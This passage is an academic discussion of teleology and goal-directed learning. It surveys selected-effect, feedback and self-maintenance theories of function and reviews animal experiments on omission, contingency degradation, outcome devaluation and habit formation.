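If ends come from a history of selection, a creature without such a history has no ends. In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking in a swamp and, by chance, rearranging the particles of a tree into an exact copy of him. The copy, Swampman, would walk and talk as Davidson did. Most people at first think that Swampman's heart would be for pumping blood and that he would reach for a glass in order to drink.

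Millikan had already accepted the opposite conclusion in her own thought experiment about a double that forms by accident. She writes that the double's eyes are not for seeing and that when it scratches an itch, the scratching has no purpose. Nothing about the double could be defective, because it "falls under no norms".

This gives strange results when applied to learning. An accidental copy of Natasha would avoid blackberries and go just as hungry, but it would have made no mistake. An accidental copy of Eric would learn to press the lever at the same rate as the original. On Millikan's account, its pressing would have no function, because its learning mechanism would have no function to pass on. On Artiga's account, its pressing would be for food after enough rewards, because its later presses would repeat earlier ones that had brought food. The copy could then learn to act for ends, but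 it could never mislearn, because its learning mechanism would still have no evolved function.

Millikan defends her view by saying that she is offering what she calls a theoretical definition of purpose, like a chemist's definition of water as H<sub>2</sub>O, rather than describing what people have in mind when they talk of purposes. Just as fool's gold can deceive competent English speakers without being gold, the double can have all the outward marks of purpose without having purposes. She argues that in the actual world nothing nearly so complex and so well suited to surviving has ever come about without a history of selection. The marks are therefore reliable evidence of purpose, as litmus paper turning red is of acidity, but they are not what purpose is.

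This also answers the older complaint that William Harvey discovered what the heart is for without knowing anything about natural selection. He could do so just as people could recognise water long before they knew any chemistry. Neander, in *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), supports the same theory of functions but doesn't want to argue for it this way. She holds, against Millikan, that analysing concepts has an important place in the philosophy of science.

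The comparison with water has a weak point. Being H<sub>2</sub>O explains why water boils and freezes as it does, but a history of selection does not explain in the same way how a rat presses a lever, since the accidental copy presses it just as well. Some defenders answer that history instead explains why the same cluster of abilities recurs in unrelated animals. That is a good reason for biologists to group such animals together, but it is less clearly a reason to deny that the copy is pressing the lever to get food.

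Nguyen, in *A Functional Naturalism*, tries to make the objection harder to dismiss as fantasy. Chemists are trying to build simple cells from non-living molecules, with a container, a metabolism and a store of information that controls them. Nguyen calls the first such cell Eve. One part of Eve takes in resources and turns them into growth and repair, and Nguyen holds that this is its function, though Eve has no ancestors. To answer the obvious reply that the function comes from Eve's makers, as a watch's does, Nguyen imagines a chemist, Alice, who hits her head and comes to believe that the metabolising part stores the information and the information store runs the metabolism. She then builds an exact duplicate of Eve, called Steve. Steve's metabolising part would still keep Steve alive, although it has no history of selection and Alice did not intend it to do this.

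A selected-effect theorist can reply that keeping Steve alive is what the part does, not what it is for. Millikan says much the same about clouds, which function as rain producers in the water cycle without having rain as their purpose. Garson points out in *How to be a function pluralist* that biologists sometimes use "function" just for what a part contributes to a larger system, so the theorist can grant Steve functions in that sense. The question is then whether Steve differs from a cloud in any way that matters to purpose. One possible difference is that Steve's parts keep Steve going, but on the selected-effect account that is irrelevant to purpose.

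### Whether survival can be a standard

Even if every creature had a history of selection, William James's doubt that nature contains standards of success would remain. In the passage about survival that Bauer quotes, James complains that people who give Darwinian explanations talk "as if the mere body that owns the brain had interests". In his view, an animal's reactions simply lead to survival in some circumstances and to death in others.

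Bauer adds that lineages that die out have not broken any rule. Standards in human life affect what people do, as when a driver slows down because of a speed limit, but the same lineages would die out with or without a standard of survival. Selection does distinguish pumping, which explains why hearts exist, from thumping, which doesn't, but that doesn't show that hearts have an end. The Moon's gravity explains the tides and its magnetic field does not, yet nobody thinks that the Moon pulls in order to make tides.

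Nguyen describes a case of Mark Bedau's that raises the same difficulty. In a lifeless world, some crystals spread at the expense of others by natural selection. By the bare selected-effect definition, their features are for whatever effects helped the crystals spread, though it is hard to believe that anything in that world is for anything. A defender can add that only parts of living things have functions, but then a history of selection is no longer enough to give something a function, and the defender must explain what being alive contributes.

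Part of James's objection doesn't apply to Millikan, because her standard for a heart is pumping, not survival. Survival matters only because it determined which of the things past hearts did led to more hearts. On her view, a defective heart cannot do the thing that earlier hearts did and that explains why it exists. That is a fact about its history, and it holds whether or not anyone minds. But "supposed to" then means very little, since it only classifies things by what their predecessors did and doesn't imply that anything is worse for failing to do it.

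This thin sense may be enough for hearts, but the argument from the two mice relies on a stronger one. We readily agree that Natasha has gone wrong because she will miss good food, which is bad both for her and for her fitness. Suppose that a third mouse learns to stay beside a feeder, where it lives long and eats well but never meets a mate. On Artiga's account this mouse has mislearned, because its habit lowers its fitness. If that seems wrong, we probably judged Natasha mistaken because of her hunger rather than her ancestry. James left room for this by allowing that the judging intelligence could be the animal's own, so a mouse that wants to eat could supply its own standard.

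## The view that ends come from feedback or self-maintenance

If Natasha's aversion to blackberries is a mistake because it leaves her worse fed, the standard she fails to meet depends on how she works now, not on a history of selection. Two groups of theories propose standards of this kind. One bases them on control, the way some systems correct departures from a particular state. The other bases them on the fact that living things have to keep acting to stay alive.

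### Steering by error

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. They call behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as heading for a final condition, in which the object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. The movement of a target-seeking torpedo is purposeful in this sense. A clock's movement isn't, even though people build clocks for a purpose, because it doesn't head for any final condition.

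The torpedo works by negative feedback, which means its remaining distance from the goal controls what it does next. If it veers too far left, the signal from the target turns it right. Positive feedback, as in some amplifiers, adds to a signal instead of correcting it. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve the word "teleological" for behaviour controlled by negative feedback. This definition doesn't require a future event to cause a present one, because the torpedo responds to where the target is now.

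Rosenblueth and colleagues are less clear about quick movements. A snake may strike at a frog so fast that nothing it sees can alter the strike. They class such a strike as purposeful but not teleological, although they have just written that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. Learning also doesn't need feedback during the act, since a snake that misses and aims differently next time has learned from a strike it could not correct.

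### The marble in the bowl

The philosopher Ernest Nagel, building on work by Gerd Sommerhoff, gave a more general account in which goal-directed systems have two properties, persistence and plasticity. A system is persistent if it returns to its course after a disturbance, and plastic if it can reach the same result from different starting points or by different routes. Nagel's example was the water content of human blood. When it is much above or below 90 per cent, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it, until it returns to normal.

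A marble in a bowl also has both marks. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and if someone pushes it away it rolls back. Yet hardly anyone thinks the marble is trying to get there. Rosenblueth and colleagues can exclude it, because they count behaviour as purposeful only if the object itself supplies the energy. But they class a bird's soaring as passive for the same reason, so an albatross's glide home to its nest would not count as purposeful either.

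Nagel tried to exclude the marble by requiring the variables that govern a goal-directed system to be independent of one another. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, gives a counterexample to each of several readings of this condition. If the system needs two independent variables, a pendulum on a rubber band qualifies, since gravity pulls on the bob and temperature changes the band's length. If it needs two independent restoring forces, a steel bob swinging above a magnet qualifies. If the restoring forces must also be coordinated, the condition wrongly excludes the kidneys and muscles, which respond to the blood separately.

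Nagel's later version concerned how the parts are connected. A Watt governor uses spinning arms to regulate the speed of a steam engine. When the governor is unhooked from the engine, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, so the match between them comes from how they are connected and not from a law of nature alone. Bedau replies that the same is true of the marble in the bowl. If the bowl shatters, pushing the marble aside no longer produces a force that brings it back.

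Bedau concludes that the marble's movement is not goal-directed because it benefits nobody. He imagines an animal whose organ of balance is a marble-like object in a bowl-like cavity. The object moves exactly as any marble would, but its movement is now good for the animal and belongs to a goal-directed system. However, the example is better evidence about functions than about goals, because the organ's function is to keep the animal upright, but only the animal is trying to stay upright.

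Marbles are only one reason Okasha thinks that attempts to define goal-directedness by outward behaviour have failed. Another is that a salmon can swim towards its home stream after the stream has dried up, when no goal is left to send it signals. He suggests that people may be projecting goals onto nature unless goal-directed processes share something internal, such as a representation of the goal. Nagel was once open to a similar doubt. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* (Suppes, 2012) quotes a 1961 passage in which Nagel recalled that people before Newton regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, and left open whether the distinction between goal-directed and other processes has any objective basis.

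The biologist Daniel McShea accepts that a marble in a bowl is goal-directed. According to his field theory, persistence and plasticity come from a larger structure that surrounds a thing and directs it wherever it strays. *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (Babcock and McShea, 2023) gives the example of sea turtles, which find the beach where they hatched by tracking the Earth's magnetic field. Dung beetles use the Milky Way to roll their dung straight away from the pile, and they lose their way when experimenters fit them with shields that block the sky. Arctic mosquitoes also form a field, which drives caribou towards places with fewer mosquitoes. Babcock and McShea think goal-directedness comes in degrees, and that the marble has very little of it.

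Field theory explains how a turtle gets back on course, but not what makes that course its own. Two turtles from different beaches could start at the same point in the same magnetic field and head for different places, so the difference in their goals must lie in the turtles. Learning raises the same problem. After one bad meal, a rat avoids a food it used to eat, although its surroundings haven't changed. Babcock and McShea could reply that they count wants as fields too, since a field need only be external to the part it guides. But calling a want a field does not explain how results change what the rat wants.

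### A thermostat that retunes itself

Suppose a heating and cooling unit measures how far a room is from 20 degrees and then changes the temperature by k times that distance in the opposite direction. The number k is its gain. If the room is e degrees off at one reading, at the next it is off by

(1 − k)e.

With a gain of 0.75, the unit removes three-quarters of the error at each step. With a gain of 3, it overshoots, and each step leaves an error twice as large in the opposite direction. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a light-seeking machine that misses its target because of similar swings. They compare it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, whose hand shakes more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth.

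A second unit starts with the same gain but halves it whenever it overshoots. In the table, both rooms start 1 degree too warm.

| Reading | Fixed unit, degrees from 20 | Retuning unit, degrees from 20 | Retuning unit's gain for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | 3 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | +4 | +1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | −8 | +0.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 | +16 | +0.06 | 0.75 |

Suppose someone resets both rooms to 20 degrees, and the next day sunshine warms each by 1 degree. The fixed unit repeats the same growing swings. The retuning unit brings its room to within a quarter of a degree in one step, because its earlier overshoots changed how it corrects. Both units regulate, but only the retuning unit has also learned, at least in the psychologists' broad sense.

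Good performance alone would not show this, because a unit that left the factory with its gain fixed at 0.75 would control the room just as well from then on. The factory might have found that gain through lineage-level correction, by building units with many different gains and copying only the ones that kept a room steady. To tell the two histories apart, an engineer could move both units to a room where a gain of 0.75 overshoots and see which one changes its gain.

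W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and early cyberneticist, explained adaptation with two feedback loops. In the first, an animal and its surroundings affect each other from moment to moment. A kitten, for example, moves nearer to a fire as the fire cools and further away as it warms. The second loop runs through what he called essential variables, such as body temperature, which must stay within limits if the animal is to survive. When one of these goes outside its limits, the animal's way of reacting keeps changing until the variable stays within them. Ashby built a machine of four linked units, the homeostat, to show that this could work. If a needle on one unit swung too far, a switch gave the unit a new setting at random, and the switching continued until the needles settled.

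Ashby's second loop is a good model of how an individual can correct its own way of correcting, but it doesn't establish whose end the correction serves. Suppose someone keeps opening and shutting a window, so that the retuning unit's room swings between too warm and too cold. The unit treats each swing as its own overshoot, and six of them reduce its gain from 0.75 to about 0.01. From then on it removes only about 1 per cent of any error at each step. Nothing raises the gain again, because the unit registers overshoots but not sluggishness. This looks like mislearning, but the same circuit would have worked as intended if the designer had wanted a unit that gradually stops interfering with the room.

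### Systems that keep themselves going

Keeping a room at 20 degrees does not help to keep a thermostat in existence, but a heart pumps blood to the lungs and liver, which help to keep the heart alive. *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno 2009) bases functions on this kind of mutual dependence, which it calls closure. Roughly, a part has the function of doing something if doing it helps to maintain an organisation that in turn maintains the part. The function then helps to explain why the part is still there, as on the selected-effect account, but the explanation concerns how the body works now. On the closure account, Steve, the cell that a confused chemist put together, would therefore have functions.

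On this view the marble has no ends, since its rolling does not help to maintain the marble or the bowl. Other physical systems are harder to exclude. *On the naturalisation of teleology* (2022) objects that autocatalysis, in which a chemical reaction produces a substance that speeds up that reaction, sustains itself without having any end. A defender can reply that closure requires several different parts, each contributing to the whole in its own way. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, require a network of interdependent structures that channel the body's processes, as blood vessels channel blood. They think it very unlikely that anything outside biology has closure, though they treat simpler self-organising systems as an open question.

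The reply narrows the account but doesn't explain why mutual dependence should create a standard. Bedau observes that the vortex in a draining bath needs a steady supply of water, yet the water isn't good for the vortex, because a vortex has no interests. Adding parts that depend on one another would make the vortex more like an organism. But someone who agrees with William James that survival is only an onlooker's hypothesis will ask why the added parts should make anything good or bad for the vortex.

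Reproduction is another difficulty, since a finch's courtship does not help keep that finch alive. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, answer that parent and offspring can belong to one organisation that maintains itself across generations. This gives courtship a function, but only by looking beyond the individual, which the self-maintenance account had seemed to make unnecessary.

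The philosopher Mark Bickhard accepts that self-maintenance creates standards, but he argues that a creature can learn from an error only if the creature itself can detect it. For example, a bacterium's swimming helps keep it alive only if there is food ahead. Bickhard calls a condition like this a dynamic presupposition. If the bacterium is swimming towards a sweetener that it cannot digest, the presupposition is false, but nothing in the bacterium detects this. An error that shows up only when a biologist compares the creature with its ancestors cannot guide what the creature does next.

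For Bickhard, a creature can detect an error if it is prepared for an act to lead to a certain result and the result doesn't follow. It doesn't have to step outside itself to compare its thoughts with the world. A finch whose nervous system is ready for blood when it pecks can register that none has come. On Bickhard's view, a creature learns for its own sake only if its survival depends on its errors and it can detect them. The retuning thermostat can detect overshoots in much the same way as the finch, but its survival doesn't depend on them. The bacterium fails the other requirement, because it can't detect the error that its survival depends on.

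### An infant reaching for the wrong box

In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama apply the idea of self-maintenance to behaviour. A habit maintains itself because each performance strengthens the nerves and muscles that produce it. They write that a single habit is more like a parasite than an agent. But when many habits depend on one another, they make up a way of life that can persist or break down, and any one habit can help or harm the rest.

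They treat a goal as something like a valley that draws behaviour towards it, but add that a goal loses its pull once the agent has achieved it, and that failure has consequences. Without these conditions, wherever a system ended up would count as its goal, so nothing could fail, and the final goal of every living thing would be to die. An agent that fails may adjust its method, try a different one, or give up and turn to something else that serves a wider goal, but one that repeats the same act forever, whatever the result, is not goal-directed. In their example, a guest at a party who finds no ginger ale in the refrigerator looks in the pantry, then goes to a shop and finally to a café.

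So far this is close to Bauer's sensitivity to success and failure. Barandiaran and Rama add an account of where the standard comes from. They argue that errors are failures of coordination among an agent's own habits and goals. Their main case is the A-not-B error, which Jean Piaget described in infants of about 8 to 12 months. An experimenter hides a toy at place A, and the infant finds it there at least three times. The experimenter then hides it at place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant reaches for A again.

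Infants are more likely to make the mistake after more trials at A, and they largely stop making it at around 12 months. They rarely make it if they only have to look for the toy, and they do better at B if they stand instead of sit. In an experiment by Gavin Bremner, infants who had reached to their left for A moved to the opposite side of the table. They then succeeded at B, because reaching to their left now took them to B.

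Barandiaran and Rama, following the psychologists Esther Thelen and Linda Smith, explain these results as a conflict between two tendencies. Earlier reaches have left a motor memory that pulls the infant towards A, while the memory of seeing the toy disappear pulls towards B. Sometimes the infant looks at B while reaching for A. The error is this lack of coordination, and we can identify it without knowing anything about the infant's ancestors.

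A clash between looking and reaching doesn't by itself show which of them is wrong. The reach is wrong because the infant wants the toy. Barandiaran and Rama can say this, since they also count a mismatch between means and end as incoordination, but then the goal explains more of the error than the clash does. If the infant had forgotten about B and both looked and reached towards A, its movements would be perfectly coordinated, but it still wouldn't get the toy. Infants can also succeed without correcting anything, as Bremner's did when they got the toy by repeating an old movement.

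Some evidence suggests that infants notice the failure. They look towards other people more often just after searching in the wrong place, which suggests that they expected to find the toy. Infants typically repeat the error for five to seven trials before they begin to search at B. But they also see the toy go into B on each of those trials, so repeated watching alone might explain the change. Barandiaran and Rama were surprised to find little published on what infants do immediately after a failed search, though psychologists told them that some go straight on to B. An experiment could separate the two explanations by letting some infants search the empty place while others only watch the toy being hidden at B the same number of times. If failure matters, the infants who searched should correct themselves sooner.

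### Learned behaviour that harms the learner

Learned habits can be both flexible and destructive. A person addicted to a drug who loses one supplier may find another, which shows persistence and plasticity in getting the drug. On a pure feedback account, the habit has an end and achieves it, and the account gives no further basis for judging whether the habit is a mistake. A follower of Ashby can add that the drug will eventually push essential variables outside their limits. But if the harm comes too slowly to change the habit, those limits matter for survival without acting as feedback on the drug-taking.

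The organisational account can easily call the drug habit harmful, because the habit damages the body that sustains it. That judgement is harder for Barandiaran and Rama to make, since they regard an agent's web of habits as an organisation that depends on its metabolism but is distinct from it. A person's friendships, routines and work might all come to fit around the drug, so that the habits support one another while the body deteriorates. The drug-taking would then succeed by the habits' standard and fail by the body's. Barandiaran and Rama don't say which standard should prevail, because they leave aside the question of how the body's standards carry over to behaviour.

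Natasha's aversion raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. She looks for food, smells blackberries and turns away, and none of these habits interferes with the others. Her aversion is a mistake only if we judge it by how well she is fed. By that standard, the mateless mouse beside the feeder has learned nothing wrong. But if the mouse's organisation extends across generations, as Saborido and colleagues propose for reproductive traits, then the mouse is failing, and the verdict is again close to the one based on fitness.

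Bickhard's demand seems not to count Natasha's mistake as an error, because she never detects it. He could answer that she only needs the capacity to detect it. If hunger drove her to try a blackberry and she stayed well, she could discover that the food was safe and change her behaviour. The retuning thermostat lacks this capacity once its gain has fallen too low, because no part of it registers that it is responding too slowly.

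## The view that a learner must represent its goal, and the animal experiments

Bickhard requires a learner to be able to detect its own errors. A stricter view adds that the learner must act because it knows what its act brings about and wants that result. The psychologists Heyes and Dickinson defend a version of this view in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), having first proposed it in 1990. On their account, an act is goal-directed only if a belief that the act causes a certain outcome and a desire for that outcome together produce it. For example, a rat's lever press is directed at food only if the rat presses because it knows that pressing brings food and it wants food now.

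Dickinson's later definition, quoted in *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes*, uses representations instead of beliefs and desires. The animal must represent the causal link between act and outcome, as well as the outcome's current value. These representations must interact in a way that makes the act a sensible means to the goal.

### Why a represented goal might be needed

Bauer rejects this view but explains its appeal. People can describe almost any process as if it happened for the sake of its result, and a represented goal offers a clear way to tell which of these descriptions are literally true. It also removes the suspicion that a future event is acting on the present, because a rat's present representation of food can make it press a lever before the food arrives.

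However, a representation can be wrong, so it needs its own standard of correctness. Bauer points out that Dretske, who denied that plants have purposes, elsewhere relied on natural functions to explain representation. If representations depend on natural functions, there are some ends that no creature represents. The stricter view could still be right about what makes an animal's act goal-directed, but it would not be a complete theory of ends.

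One practical reason Heyes and Dickinson want strict criteria is that people readily explain behaviour by beliefs and desires, and are tempted to do so even when a sunflower turns towards the light. Another is that an animal that evolved to do the right thing in its usual surroundings will look sensible there whether or not it knows anything. Heyes and Dickinson conclude that experimenters have to put animals in situations where the usual links between acts and results no longer hold. The dummy booby that never bleeds would be a test of this kind.

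### Pigeons that peck their food away

Pigeons will peck at a small disc, called a key, if it regularly lights up just before food arrives, even though the food would come anyway. Brown and Jenkins found that 68 of 70 pigeons pecked the key at some point in 160 trials, as Lewon and Domjan (2026) recount in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*. Food that happened to arrive soon after a peck might have strengthened the pecking, but this couldn't explain a bird's first peck.

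An omission test removes the coincidence, because the experimenter cancels the reward whenever the animal performs the act. In Williams and Williams's 1969 experiment, a key lit up for six seconds and grain followed unless the pigeon had pecked. All ten birds that had this rule from the start began to peck, and nine kept pecking. Other birds had previously earned grain by pecking, and when the rule changed they pecked slightly less but continued for more than 1,000 trials. In an earlier test with dogs, one dog, Vicki, kept salivating at a signal for food through 800 trials in which salivating cancelled the food.

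The light predicts food, and that seems to be enough to make the pigeon peck. Schwartz and Williams, in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance*, tested whether the effect of pecking on the food also matters. They gave each pigeon two kinds of trial. Pecking a red key cancelled the grain, while pecking a white key didn't affect it, and the experimenters matched how often grain followed each colour. The pigeons were sensitive to the cancellation rule, although it didn't stop them pecking.

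Pigeons also differ from each other. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, note that some birds learned not to peck, and that some that couldn't stop pecking could switch to a harmless second key. Sanabria and colleagues, who left the light on after a peck, saw less persistent pecking than Williams and Williams had.

To explain the differences, Lesaint and colleagues built a computer model with two learning systems. One predicts consequences and gives each act a score, A, for how far it falls short of the best act available. The other attaches a value, V, to things that have gone with food, such as the lit key. The model then tends to choose acts that have a high value of

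(1 − w)A + wV,

where w varies between birds. Holding back gets no bonus from V. In an invented example, pecking has an A of −1 because it loses a meal, holding back has an A of 0, and the key has a V of 0.5. If w is 0.2, pecking scores −0.7 against 0 for holding back, so the bird will usually hold back. If w is 0.8, pecking scores +0.2 and the bird will usually peck. The same pigeon can therefore have learned that pecking loses food and still peck. Lesaint and colleagues set the model's parameters by hand, and they attributed the disagreement between laboratories mainly to different birds and not to the different procedures. The model shows that two such systems could produce the results, but other explanations remain open.

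The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that an animal in an omission test might reasonably believe that approaching food works if it still gets food fairly often. Heyes and Dickinson reply with the record of one pigeon over 40 trials. The bird pecked and lost its food until the light no longer predicted food, and then stopped pecking. Food followed the light again, and the bird resumed pecking. This cycle occurred twice and can continue indefinitely.

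The reply is good because the pigeon did experience the better policy. Each time it held back, it got food, and that success made it more likely to peck again. A bird that leaves a flower after emptying it also changes its behavior after succeeding, but it gets more nectar by moving on, whereas the pigeon gets less grain by pecking again.

### Chicks that chase their food away

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, put 40 hungry chicks, one at a time, in an alley with a food cup that moved whenever they did. For half of the chicks, the cup moved in the same direction as the chick and twice as far. If such a chick stood at a distance d from the cup and walked a distance x towards it, the gap became

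d − x + 2x = d + x.

If the chick walked away instead, the cup followed, and the gap shrank to d − x. The chick could therefore get its food only by walking away from it. For the other chicks, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they could approach it normally but had to walk further.

In each condition, only the cup moved for some chicks, while for others all their visible surroundings moved with it. The chicks had ten one-minute trials a day for ten days. The table gives the percentage of trials on which they reached the food.

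| | Cup alone moved | All visible surroundings moved |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as far as the chick | 35 | 22 |
| Half as far as the chick | 99 | 94 |

When Hershberger switched the apparatus off, every group reached the cup on at least 96 per cent of trials, so the chicks were able and willing to walk to food. But half of the chicks whose surroundings moved twice as far never mastered the easiest starting position, only 7.6 centimetres from the cup.

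Hershberger took this as support for William Powers's theory that animals act to bring about perceptions they intend. On his reading, the chicks had a goal, but the apparatus reversed the feedback they normally use to reach it, so their corrections increased the error. Heyes and Dickinson see no sign in such behaviour of an accurate belief about what the action does. These interpretations are compatible, because a chick that wanted the food but didn't know how its steps affected its distance from the food would satisfy the desire criterion but not the belief criterion.

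The averages also hide some learning. Chicks for which only the cup moved improved at first, because they learned to walk to a piece of glitter tape that marked the one place where they and the cup would meet. With practice they began turning towards the cup before they reached the tape, which sent the cup away, and their performance got worse.

One chick did much better than the rest of its group, although all of its surroundings moved. It learned to sidestep with its head up, apparently watching some tape above the cup, and to lower its head only when the tape was directly in front. If it stopped in the wrong place, it chased the cup like the others, but it soon gave up and went back to sidestepping. It succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials. This is the kind of individual-level correction that Bauer and Ryle have in mind, and the group's success rate of 22 per cent does not show it.

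### Whether the act makes a difference

An omission test makes an act harmful. A contingency degradation test makes it unnecessary, by supplying the reward whether or not the animal acts. The difference that an act makes to the chance of food is

D = P(food | act) − P(food | no act).

For the pigeons under omission, D was −1, because grain came on every trial without a peck and on none with one. Now suppose that a lever press brings a rat food one time in ten, and that the rat gets nothing without pressing. D is then 0.1. If the experimenter adds free food until food is as likely without a press as with one, D falls to zero. Pressing is still followed by food as often as before, but it no longer makes food more likely.

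*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes how animals usually press less once the reward comes freely. This suggests that they track more than whether food has followed their presses. But free food might also reduce pressing in a simpler way, by filling the animals up or rewarding whatever else they happen to be doing.

*Controlling one's world* addresses this problem with an experiment on marmosets. The monkeys learned two actions, each of which produced a different juice. In some sessions the experimenters also gave free juice of the kind the monkey was earning, and in others they gave a different kind. Either free juice would fill the monkey up or reward other activities, but only the matching one made the action unnecessary. The marmosets responded less when the free juice matched, as expected if they knew which action produced which juice.

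### When the animal no longer wants the food

Even an animal that correctly believes its act produces an outcome has no reason to perform the act if the outcome has lost its value. In an outcome devaluation test, the experimenter therefore changes the outcome's value separately from the act. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind regardless of what they did. Away from the lever, they then made some rats averse to the food they had earned by pressing and others averse to the free food. They did this by letting a rat eat the food and then injecting the rat with lithium chloride, which made it ill.

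When the rats returned to the lever, those with an aversion to the earned food pressed less. No food arrived during this test, so they couldn't have learned to press less by pressing and receiving something they now disliked. They had learned separately that pressing brings this food and that this food is now unpleasant, and they had to combine the two. Adams and Dickinson also checked that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a general loss of appetite doesn't explain the difference.

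Sensitivity to success and failure alone can't produce this result. Pressing had never brought a rat a food it disliked, so the rats had no such failure to learn from when they were tested. A representation of the outcome explains how they could change their behavior before pressing failed.

The original experiment leaves open a simpler explanation. The lever might attract a rat because it goes with food, as a lit key attracts a pigeon, and an aversion to the food might make the lever less attractive. Dickinson and colleagues tested this in 1996 with a pole that rats could push one way for one food and the other way for another. After the experimenters devalued one of the foods, the rats pushed less often in the direction that had earned it. Since the rats pushed the same pole for both foods, its attractiveness can't explain their choice of direction.

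Later experimenters often devalue a food by letting animals eat their fill of it. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026), mice pressed a lever for one flavour of a liquid food. They had 45 minutes of access to that flavour before one test and to a different flavour before another. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for than after filling up on the other. They had consumed similar amounts before both tests, so the difference was not just due to being fuller.

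But hunger or thirst alone does not determine how much an animal wants something. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes rats that learned, while hungry, to get food pellets by one action and sugar solution by another. The experimenters then made them thirsty. The rats did not work harder for the sugar solution unless they had already drunk it while thirsty. Likewise, rats that learn to press for food when hungry do not immediately press less once they are well fed. They have to eat the food in their new state to learn what it is now worth to them.

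A rat's desire for an outcome depends on what happened when it last consumed that outcome. An experimenter who made the rats thirsty, saw no change in their behaviour and concluded that they had no goal would therefore be wrong, as Heyes and Dickinson warn. This dependence also qualifies the contrast between representing a goal and learning from results.

### Habits

Adams (1982) trained some rats for 100 rewarded lever presses and others for 500, then devalued the food. In a later test, the rats trained for 100 presses pressed less than similarly trained rats whose food was still good, but those trained for 500 pressed as much as their counterparts. Psychologists call the second group's behaviour a habit, in a narrower sense than Ryle's, meaning that the situation triggers the act regardless of the outcome's current value.

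A simple learning rule shows how success could produce such an act. Let h be the strength of the link between the lever and pressing, and let each rewarded press change h to

h + a(1 − h).

If a is 0.01 and h starts at zero, h is about 0.63 after 100 rewarded presses and 0.99 after 500. Reward strengthens the link, but h contains no information about what the reward was, so a later change in the food's value doesn't affect h until the rat presses and receives the food again.

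Having a choice of actions during training may matter more than the amount of practice. Colwill and Rescorla found that rats trained at length on two actions with different outcomes remained sensitive to devaluation. Dickinson's explanation is that an animal pressing steadily for a single outcome no longer gets evidence about P(food | no act), the probability of food when it doesn't press, so it loses track of the difference that pressing makes. Klossek and colleagues (2011) tested the idea with preschool children who earned video clips. Children who had been able to choose between two actions during training avoided the action whose clip had become boring. Children who had practised the actions one at a time chose both equally, although the two groups had performed them equally often.

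Habits raise the question of whether learning can be directed at an end when the act it produces is not. The overtrained rat presses the lever because pressing brought food in the past, and the habit would eventually fade if pressing no longer brought food. The learning was therefore sensitive to success and failure in Bauer's sense. But on Heyes and Dickinson's criteria, the rat is not now pressing for food, because no present desire for food contributes to the act.

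This is not a contradiction, because what built a disposition can differ from what triggers it now. A defender of represented goals could add that the rat represented the food early in training and that the habit grew out of those goal-directed presses. But the rule above would also produce a habit in an animal that had never represented anything, and the animal's successes and failures would shape that habit in the same way. Heyes and Dickinson's criteria therefore work better as an account of which acts are goal-directed than of which learning is.

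Researchers have had more difficulty producing habits in people than in rats. Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that extra training made people less sensitive to devaluation, as it had with Adams's rats. But *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes five failed attempts to induce habits. A later preregistered experiment across four laboratories found no overall effect of the amount of training.

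Some researchers suggest that people form habits so quickly in these tasks that further practice adds nothing. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) proposes instead that the devaluation often fails. Experimenters can't force volunteers to keep eating, overeating in front of others is embarrassing, and some people misunderstand the task. A person who still wants the snack, or who thinks the experimenter wants more presses, would keep responding without having formed a habit. With money instead of food as the reward, the amount of training again made no difference.

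*Kicking the habit* (2018) raises a related problem. It reports that, in other tests, people whose behaviour looked habitual knew about the outcomes, and this knowledge could have been guiding them. Changing the contingency does not solve the problem either. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) tried a test in which responding starts to prevent the reward, and report that it did not detect habit induction in people (*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*).

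This shows that the tests are better at detecting goals than habits, but not that people lack habits. An animal that stops pressing for a food it has come to dislike must have somehow connected pressing with the food. An animal that keeps pressing may have a habit, but it may also still want the food or not have understood the change.

### Crickets and the digger wasp

Insects can also pass a devaluation test. In *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets?* (2021), experimenters gave thirsty crickets an odour paired with water four times, at five-minute intervals. A day later they let the crickets drink their fill, and the crickets no longer preferred the odour. Control experiments ruled out a loss of the ability or motivation to search. After extended training, however, crickets kept their preference even when they weren't thirsty. In honeybees, pairing sugar with bitter quinine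 reduced the response to an odour that had predicted sugar.

The result is evidence that crickets represent the water that the odour predicts, but not that they know what their own acts bring about, because in training the water came whatever the cricket did. A devaluation test therefore supports the claim that an animal has a belief about its act only if other evidence, such as a contingency test, shows that the animal is responding to what the act does. Responding promptly to a change in need is a poor guide to whether an animal understands its own acts. The crickets lost interest in the odour as soon as they had drunk enough, while a newly fed rat may go on pressing until it has tasted the food again.

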